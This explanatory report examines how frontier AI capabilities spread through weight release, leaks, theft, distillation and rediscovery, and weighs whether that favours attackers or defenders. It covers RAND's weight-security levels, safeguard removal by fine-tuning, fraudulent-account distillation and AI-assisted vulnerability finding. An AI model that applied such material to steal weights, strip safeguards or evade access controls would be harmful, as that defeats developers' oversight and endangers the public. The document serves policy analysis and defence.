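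Uranium and plutonium also give off radiation that instruments can detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent. No instrument can show from outside a building whether a disk holds a dangerous model. Even an inspector who had the file couldn't tell from its weights what the model can do, because researchers have no generally accepted way to do this.

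Inspectors would also need more access than they do for nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that inspectors can check nuclear agreements without learning much about how a country designs its missiles or centrifuges. To check an AI agreement, they might have to examine a model's code or weights, which the owner most wants to keep secret.

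A nuclear warhead destroys itself when it explodes, so a country with ten warheads can use them ten times at most. Running an AI model leaves its file unchanged, so the same copy can help with a thousand attacks in a day.

Some physical weapons are more like software than others. A skilled person can grow a small sample of a disease organism into a large stock. Bomb designs are also easy to copy, and governments have never contained them well, but Libya could not use the designs it had without fissile material. Somebody with a model's weights needs only processors to run the model, and processors are widely sold and have thousands of harmless uses.

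### How long a copy takes

Developers often store each parameter in two bytes. Stored this way, a model with 27 billion parameters is 54 gigabytes, or 432 gigabits, and a connection that carries one gigabit a second can move it in about 7 minutes. A model with 744 billion parameters is about 1.5 terabytes and takes about 3.3 hours to move over the same connection.

These sizes match real models. *Qwen3.6-27B* (Willison, 2026) puts Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model at 55.6 gigabytes. Willison also tried a 16.8-gigabyte version that someone had made by rounding the parameters to about five bits each. Rounding usually lowers quality somewhat.

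| File | Size | Over a one-gigabit link | Over a home upload of 20 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, compressed | 16.8 GB | 2 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| 27 billion parameters, two bytes each | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 6 hours |
| 744 billion parameters, two bytes each | 1,488 GB | 3.3 hours | 7 days |

Real transfers are a little slower, because addressing and error-checking use part of the connection's capacity. A security team has some chance of noticing and stopping a three-hour transfer, but hardly any chance with a seven-minute one.

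Export rules are harder to enforce for AI models than for physical weapons. A customs officer can open a crate of weapons, but transfers of models are much less visible, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Officials have to prove violations afterwards, for example by searching a company's computers for evidence.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and even the company's own non-citizen staff, so Anthropic switched the models off for everybody that night, as Fortune (2026) reported. Two weeks later, the government lifted the restriction for a list of organisations, according to Tech Policy Press.

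Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the reason for the order, which the company understood to be a way around Fable's safeguards. But the company could obey within hours because its customers had only ever used the models over the internet.

Alibaba couldn't take Qwen3.6-27B out of circulation. It could delete its own download page, but another user has already republished Qwen's files on Hugging Face, and Mirai, a company that adapts models to run on Apple computers, has published a compressed version there. Nobody knows how many people have private copies.

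Asking people to delete their copies would not work either. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and each is 99.9 per cent likely to delete it on request. On average, 10 copies would survive, and the chance of no copies surviving would be about 1 in 22,000. One surviving copy is enough to replace all the others. A 54-gigabyte model takes 7.2 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link. If everyone with a copy sent it to one new person every 7.2 minutes, a single copy would become more than 10,000 in an hour and 41 minutes. By contrast, if governments destroyed 99.9 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads, about a dozen would remain, and rebuilding the rest would take years.

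People can also change their copies, for instance by retraining a model so that it stops refusing requests. Changed copies of a banned model are harder to find, because websites can recognise a known file by a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, and changing even one parameter gives a different fingerprint. If the developer later finds that the model is dangerous, it can publish a safer version but cannot make anybody install it.

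Even if every copy disappeared, somebody could train a similar model. Kembery cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. If past trends continue, which they may not, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $100,000 five years later.

A released model may become less useful to attackers over time, because its weights stay the same while defenders install better software. However, people can also build better agent software around it, as the Toronto team did with a model from the year before.

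### Copying is cheap but running is not

At one byte per parameter, the 744-billion-parameter model needs 744 gigabytes of processor memory to hold its weights, which takes at least ten processors with 80 gigabytes each. It needs more memory for the text it is working on. vLLM's *GLM-5*, a guide to running a model of this size, lists eight processors with 141 gigabytes each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total.

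Somebody with less memory could leave the weights on a disk and read them when needed, but this is very slow. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion of its weights for each token, and the selection changes from token to token, so the whole file has to be available. If each weight takes up one byte and the disk reads 5 gigabytes a second, reading the 40 gigabytes for one token takes 8 seconds, and a reply of 1,000 tokens takes more than two hours.

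The need for processors therefore limits how many copies can work at once and how fast. A thief could store a thousand copies of the larger model on ordinary hard drives, but would need about 10,000 processors to run them all. At $2 an hour each, renting them would cost $20,000 an hour, and a customer who wanted so many would attract attention. Kembery quotes earlier research that describes computing hardware as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that governments can find, withhold and count it, as they can uranium.

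This protects against some attacks more than others. Breaking into thousands of companies at once takes many copies or very fast ones. Somebody who wants advice on a single attack needs only one copy, and ten processors at the same price cost $20 an hour. One copy can also serve several users at once, so there can be more agents than copies.

Better small models weaken the limit. Alibaba claims that its 27-billion-parameter model beats a 397-billion-parameter model from the previous generation on all major coding tests, although the older model's file is about fifteen times as large, according to Willison. Developers tend to choose flattering comparisons, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI found that a gaming processor costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data end in August 2025, and it warns that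 the real gap may be somewhat longer because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests.

Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If this continued, work that costs $20 an hour now would cost $2 to $4 in a year. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips will not be a permanent point of control, partly because of more efficient software.

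The cost of running a model therefore delays attackers more than it stops them. Somebody with one home computer cannot run the largest models, but may only have to wait until a developer publishes a small model that can do the same work.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to stop useful software from spreading, by restricting exports of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, encryption was almost entirely a military technology, and American law treated it as a munition, so a company needed a licence for each foreign customer. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to keep reading other countries' messages. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how these controls worked and why they collapsed.

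A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key. In 1992, the government agreed to speed up approval of products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could crack a 40-bit key in about a month, but would have needed about 5,500 years to crack a 56-bit key.

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, had already written Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program with much longer keys. It appeared in 1991 and soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without giving a reason. Meanwhile MIT Press, a university publisher, printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not try to stop it, probably because the American Constitution protects books.

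Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, argued that publishing code electronically was free speech too. He won in two courts, but the second withdrew its decision to rehear the case. The government then changed its rules and persuaded the court there was nothing left to decide.

The new rules, issued in January 2000, largely abandoned the limits on key length. Anybody could post open-source encryption online after notifying an official. By then, businesses needed encryption to sell things over the internet, and programmers around the world could add it to free software that had left the United States without it.

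Diffie and Landau still judge that export controls held back the spread of encryption for forty of their fifty years. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and making a separate version for the home market was expensive, so many sold the same weak encryption to everyone. This helped the intelligence agencies, which have to pick out interesting messages quickly and cannot if too many are unreadable. But it left ordinary Americans with poorer security. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once headed the government's export-control office, lists encryption among the technologies where strict American controls encouraged other countries to develop their own.

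The controls mostly kept strong encryption from people who used whatever came with their computer, but did little to stop anyone who went looking for it. That was acceptable when the aim was to read as many messages as possible. It would be much less acceptable for a model that could help cause a disaster, because one determined user might be enough to cause one.

In some ways AI should be easier to control than encryption was. One skilled programmer could write the encryption program PGP, and almost any computer could run it. Only a few companies can afford to develop a frontier model, so a government can deal with those companies before the weights get out. Exporting a model as a printed book, as was done with PGP's source code, would also be impractical, since 27 billion parameters at 500 to a page would fill 54 million pages. A court might also be less willing to treat weights as speech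 than source code, because people can't read weights the way programmers read code.

AI is harder to control in other ways. American companies dominated the computer industry when the encryption rules were strictest, but Chinese companies already publish some of the best open-weight models. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed extending export controls to model weights, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, but the Trump administration dropped the plan that May. SIPRI notes that export rules also generally exempt software that is already public, so publishing a model's weights largely removes them from the controls.

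If controls fail, AI could also do more harm than encryption. In 1996, an expert panel advising Congress concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, since it mostly protects the people who use it. A capable AI model can protect people too, but it can also carry out an attack.

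## How do powerful models leave their developers' control?

A frontier model usually starts out only on its developer's servers. Other people can gain the same abilities if the developer publishes the weights, somebody steals them, a rival trains its own model on the original's answers, or other researchers work out how to build something as good. Developers decide whether to publish, and they can defend against theft and imitation, but they have little influence over what other people discover.

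### Publishing the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it privately, adapt it and keep it permanently. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts these as benefits, because users need not send their data to the developer and researchers can study the model's inner workings. But the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or take the model back. It must therefore take most of its precautions before release, such as testing the model or leaving dangerous material out of its training data.

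Closed models have stayed ahead of open-weight models so far, which gives defenders some time to prepare before anyone can download a model of the same ability. Researchers measure the lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, on an index combining many tests, the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. It had put the lag at three months in October 2025.

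These numbers are rough. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so by these scores K2.6 was at least five months behind. But K2.6's uncertainty range, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the score of GPT-5.5, which was released three days later. Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, though some of the difference may come from outside companies hosting the open models badly.

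In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in hacking. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been a leader in hacking. In 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

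The lag for hacking may not have kept shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so comparing their figures doesn't show whether the lag has grown or shrunk.

When closed models are improving quickly, an open-weight model only a few months behind can also be much less capable. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it appeared, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32,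 while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 real flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

The lag for other dangers may differ from both the general lag and the one for hacking. It varies even among harmless tasks. Epoch found that open-weight models were about seven months behind at understanding pictures of furniture assembly. In biology, the lag could be longer if developers leave virology papers out of the training data, which would hardly affect a model's ability to program. It could be shorter if the relevant ability comes mostly from published papers that every developer already uses. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. Where the bottleneck is laboratory skill or fissile material, a lag in test scores is weak evidence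 of how soon anyone could build a weapon.

### Safeguards that survive a download

People who have a model's weights can usually remove its safeguards, and some developers release open-weight models with minimal safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests.

Researchers have tried to train models to refuse harmful requests in a way that later training cannot easily undo. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported promising results in 2024, but later that year Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the test conditions could make such protections fail. Attackers who have a copy of a model can work on it for years, so a safeguard that withstands only the attacks its designers tried is of limited use.

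A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, some of them at AISI, filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still performed poorly on this subject after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. The filtering did not noticeably weaken their other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool.

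Filtering will probably help less with hacking, because a model can write good software without knowing any virology but not without knowing how programs fail. The experiment also used small models, and a larger one might infer some of what its developers had left out.

### Leaks and theft

In February 2023, Meta offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them, and within days a programmer got a version running on a laptop. The leak is not known to have caused any disaster, and Meta published the next version of the model that July.

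RAND (2024) counts LLaMA as one known case of a leading model leaking irreversibly, and a model from the French company Mistral as arguably another. Mistral said an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. The company had watermarked that copy, which can help trace a leak but does not stop people from using the file. Both leaks seem to have come from people who had received the weights legitimately, so better protection of the developers' own servers would not have prevented them.

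RAND interviewed 32 experts on how to protect model weights that a developer wants to keep private. It identified 38 kinds of attack, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. It defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
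|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

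The scale given for level 3 describes criminal groups, but an insider with almost no money may be as dangerous because they already have access. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a major risk, yet a company can reach level 2 without protecting itself against them. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. He took technical documents rather than model weights, but developers have to protect both from employees.

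At level 3, RAND calls for fewer people to have access to the weights, and for those people to work through software that makes copying difficult. At level 4, it also calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. This works because a large model's weights take up far more space than its answers. With a limit of one megabit a second and about four bytes of text per token, a link could still deliver about 31,000 tokens a second to customers, but copying out the 1.5-terabyte model discussed earlier would take about 138 days. A 54-gigabyte model would take only five days, so the method protects small models less well. A company with millions of customers would also need many such links and would have to monitor them together.

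Developers say little about how well they protect their models' weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data, to protect the weights from criminal groups and other non-state attackers. It did not claim protection against the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. The protection it claimed against outside attackers resembles RAND's level 3.

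The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most frontier developers are finishing level 2 on RAND's scale and moving towards level 3, and that a few may have started on level 4. The speaker adds that no company has said this publicly. No developer seems to have published an outside audit of its level, so the public has to rely on company statements and informed guesses.

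If the estimate is right, a leading intelligence agency could probably steal most frontier models. RAND thinks the most capable countries can carry out more than a hundred level-4 operations a year, so cost alone would not deter them. The thief gets a working model immediately and avoids the cost of training, which one estimate put at $78 million for GPT-4.

After a theft, the developer can fix the security flaw and warn governments and software companies about what the model can do, but it cannot switch off the stolen copy. A spy agency might keep the weights secret to preserve its advantage, so a theft would not necessarily spread a capability as widely as the LLaMA leak did, but that secrecy could also leave others unaware that they need to prepare.

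### Learning from another model's answers

A company can imitate a closed model without getting its weights, through a method called distillation. Developers ask a strong model many questions and train another model to give similar answers. They often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a company distills a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use.

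The imitator needs a model of its own to start from and gets an approximation of the original. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The result, called Alpaca, seemed surprisingly similar to OpenAI's model. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues then studied such models and found that they mostly picked up the original's style. People liked their confident answers, but the models improved little on tasks the examples did not cover.

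Distillation worked much better once models began to write out their reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with its own R1 model, most of which included the reasoning behind the answer. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and error instead, it solved 47 per cent. Showing a small model how a better one reasons can teach it more than it would learn by practising on its own, at least in mathematics.

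In February 2026, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still distilling its models and getting around its access restrictions. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic argued that distilled models may lack the original's safeguards and could end up in military or surveillance systems.

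The three companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions. In September 2025, DeepSeek had partly answered an earlier accusation in material published with an article in *Nature*. It said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model might have included text written by other models. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, accused Anthropic of itself stealing training data. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. The settlement makes Anthropic's complaint look inconsistent, but it is not evidence of whether the distillation took place.

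Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figures or who was behind the accounts, and the company benefits if governments restrict its Chinese competitors. Judging by its figures, those competitors may also have relied on Claude to very different degrees. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples just to teach its small models, so 150,000 exchanges with Claude could have contributed only a modest part of a new frontier model's training, while thirteen million could have contributed a lot.

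Distillation may not be the main reason Chinese models keep up. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) concludes that the simplest explanation for how Z.ai's newest model could match the leading public American ones is that Z.ai is very good at its work. The first GLM model appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT.

Distillation might instead help explain what such models cannot do. On the test with 41 browser flaws, the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent and Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this gap may be connected with distillation. This may be because closed models refuse to write exploits for ordinary customers, so an imitator collects few good examples to learn from. If this is right, refusals also slow the spread of dangerous skills to other models. But K3 may simply have had less training on this kind of work.

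Developers can close suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer uses a model, and hide its full reasoning. OpenAI already shows users only a summary of how its reasoning models reach an answer. Hiding the rest makes the models harder to imitate, but it also makes mistakes harder for honest users to find. Developers cannot recover answers that a competitor has already collected.

### When other people find the same method

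Even a company that protects its model's weights and answers will lose its lead if others learn to train models equally well. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers' techniques and know-how are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded machines, but its methods are also in documents, conversations and the memories of employees who may change jobs. Some of the most important ideas are short enough that they could leak through an overheard phone call, according to experts at the group's workshop.

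Someone who steals a method for building models still needs processors, data and engineers to produce a working one. But they can apply the method to every model they build afterwards, whereas stolen weights gradually become outdated. In early 2023, a hacker broke into a forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models. The New York Times reported the theft more than a year later.

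Competitors can often build a similar model without stealing anything. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, with the weights and a paper explaining how it made the model. OpenAI's release had shown competitors that the approach worked, which may have helped them almost as much as a leaked document. A company can slow competitors down by dividing secrets among its staff and restricting travel, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the strictest measures would change how its researchers work.

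So far, the groups that have reproduced frontier methods have been well-funded companies. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model cost only $5.6 million, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware. A criminal gang could not have repeated the work, but it could download the model because DeepSeek published the weights. Rediscovery gives a capability to one more company, and if that company releases its model, the capability becomes available to anyone.

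### How falling costs spread a capability

Better methods also lower the cost of reaching a given ability. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their uncertainty range was about 5 to 14 months, and the difference between those rates becomes very large over time. The table shows how the cost of a training run that takes $100 million today would fall over five years if the price of computing power stayed the same.

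| Time for the required computing power to halve | Reduction over five years | Cost of the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | about 4,100-fold | $24,000 |
| 8 months | about 180-fold | $550,000 |
| 14 months | about 20-fold | $5.1 million |

A small company could afford the work at any of the three rates, but a hobbyist could afford it only at the fastest. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that the largest gains from better methods depend on training at large scale, and that progress for small models has been much slower than people assumed. Rich developers may therefore have gained more from these methods than anyone working with a few processors.

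The price of using a finished model has probably fallen faster. *The Price of Progress* attributes about a threefold yearly improvement to better methods, out of the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in price mentioned earlier. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of matching a fixed score had fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. The highest figures come from short periods when companies were cutting prices sharply, so they are a poor guide to the next five years.

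Most of these estimates are about the price of tokens, but an attacker cares about the cost of a finished task. Suppose tokens cost 90 per cent less for a new model than for an old one, but the new model uses four times as many tokens per attempt and succeeds half as often. Each success then costs only 20 per cent less.

AISI's tests let us compare cost per token and cost per task for models of similar ability. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 71-fold difference. On tasks that both models always solved, the average cost was $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with V4-Pro, a 45-fold difference. GLM-5.2 was 1.8 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6 per run of the same length, but 2.5 times cheaper per task. The saving per task can therefore be much smaller or larger than the saving per token. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, and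 someone renting their own processors might pay more or less.

Difficult attacks still cost far more than these short exercises. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000, which is within the budget that RAND assigns to an amateur.

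## Does spreading this power favour attackers or defenders?

As people steal, copy and publish models, and as running them gets cheaper, more people can use them to attack or defend. Which side gains more depends on how many of the new users want to do harm and how fast everyone else can fix the weaknesses attackers would exploit.

### The many-hands argument

As an invented example, suppose that each person, group or state able to cause a catastrophe has a 0.1 per cent chance of attempting one in any given year, and that every attempt succeeds. The chance that a single actor makes no attempt that year is 0.999, so the chance that none of *n* actors makes one is 0.999ⁿ. With ten actors, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. With a thousand actors, each no more likely to attempt one than before, it is about 63 per cent.

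Real attempts often fail, as Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attack did. If only one attempt in 100 succeeded, a thousand actors would bring the yearly chance to about 1 per cent, and 100,000 would bring it to 63 per cent. AI could raise the risk both by adding actors and by helping each one succeed.

A rate of 0.1 per cent is also far too high for ordinary people, since it would mean 50,000 attempted catastrophes a year in a country of 50 million adults. If the rate were one in a million, a thousand capable actors would produce only a 0.1 per cent chance of an attempt each year. But people who go to great trouble to acquire a dangerous capability are more likely than most to want to use it. If the capability came with a chatbot that a billion people already had, its users would be much more typical, but at one in a million they would still make about a thousand attempts a year.

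Actors also influence one another, though the formula treats them as independent. A thousand fighters who obey one leader may behave like a single actor. A famous attack can inspire imitators and so lead to a cluster of attacks. For the same average number of attacks, clustering makes years with no attacks more likely but makes the bad years worse.

Risk still rises as more actors become capable of attacks, unless the newcomers also help to prevent attacks. The formula does not account for that possibility.

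### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, and inventions cannot be undone.

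His main example is a world in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government might close its physics departments or confiscate all the glass, but somebody would rediscover the method or find hidden glass. Most people would never build such a bomb, but among millions a few would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting, and the world cannot reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Devastation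 here means killing at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or cutting world economic output by more than half for over a decade.

A weapon that does more damage per attack can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could spend that year producing a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years. He also describes dangers that keeping a capability in few hands does not protect against, such as a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever of two states strikes first.

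Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sees little hope in halting technology, and argues that a general defence against easy mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of everybody in the world. In one scenario he describes, people wear cameras and microphones while software checks the recordings for signs of weapon-making. For biology he suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored suppliers make all synthetic DNA.

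A government that can spot every bomb maker can also spot every journalist's source and every opposition meeting, and it would be very hard to remove. Bostrom acknowledges this danger. The risk builds up over the years, just as the risk of an attack builds up with the number of people able to carry one out. If such a system had a 1 per cent chance each year of falling under a tyrant's control, the chance over 50 years would be about 40 per cent. Intrusive policing might also radicalise people, adding to the small group it is meant to stop.

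The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, he grants that Bostrom does not claim the world is in fact vulnerable, but writes that he has yet to see a data series showing this trend, whether with guns, germs or hacking. He also warns that policy built around extreme and unlikely cases may turn out badly, as lawyers say of laws written in response to unusual cases.

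The record on computer worms supports Hanson, since the recent major attacks have come from states rather than individual hackers. But the record can't rule out a black ball, because the first one would by definition break the trend, and this makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. The possibility of a black ball is a good reason to look closely at particular technologies, but a much weaker reason to watch everybody all the time.

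### When both sides get better tools

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how this balance changes as both sides invest more. In several of their models, extra investment first helps the attacker and later the defender. For example, when two small armies face each other along a long border, the invader can walk through an unguarded gap, but if both armies grow enough, the defender can guard the whole border.

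Software can work the same way, because attackers and defenders search the same program for the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender has not fixed. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker can use 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws on average. If the defender fixes only half of what it finds, the average is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*/2).

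| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In the middle column, better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and then help the defender. In the last column, they help the attacker throughout. In this model, better tools eventually help the defender only if it fixes more than half of the flaws it finds. Even when each side finds 99 per cent of the flaws and the defender fixes every one it finds, the attacker still has a 63 per cent chance of holding at least one usable flaw, and one may be enough.

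### Diseases and drones

Biological defences take longer to deploy than software updates. Scientists published the genome of the virus behind COVID-19 in January 2020, and one company designed its vaccine within days. But trials and manufacturing took most of the year, and regulators did not authorise the first fully tested vaccines until December. Governments have since backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even in 100 days, cases of a disease that doubled every five days would grow about a million-fold if nothing slowed the spread.

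Vaccine design is already quick, so AI that speeds it up would help less than faster trials and spare factories. Masks and good ventilation work even before anyone has identified the disease, but people have to own the masks and install the ventilation beforehand.

With drones, the balance depends mostly on price. An American Patriot interceptor missile costs roughly $4 million, while a long-range attack drone of the kind Russia fires at Ukraine may cost $40,000. If each side spends $40 million, the attacker gets 1,000 drones and the defender gets 10 interceptors, which leaves at least 990 drones with no interceptor to stop them. If both sides spend ten times as much, that number rises to 9,900, so the defender doesn't catch up as spending grows. A cheaper defence could help, and Ukraine has started to use interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. These matter more as onboard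 guidance makes attack drones harder to jam.

### What defenders found and fixed in 2026

The best evidence on defence comes from software. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. In June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain.

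Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find two versions earlier. Customers of a separate service for companies that scan their own code used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

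Open-source fixes have come much more slowly. By mid-June, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and 97 of the flaws had a fix, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and 629 had a fix (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a fix had doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by then. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real.

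These numbers somewhat understate the eventual success rate, since more than two-thirds of the reports went out after mid-June and some had only just arrived. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. A fix then has to reach users, and Anthropic counts the fixes that maintainers have released but does not know how many machines have them installed. According to the Atlantic Council, Mythos Preview can turn a recently disclosed flaw in Firefox or Windows into a working exploit within hours, for about $2,000.

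Some security specialists are unimpressed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic would not release enough detail for others to judge its figures. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. The ledger probably lags behind, because VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic.

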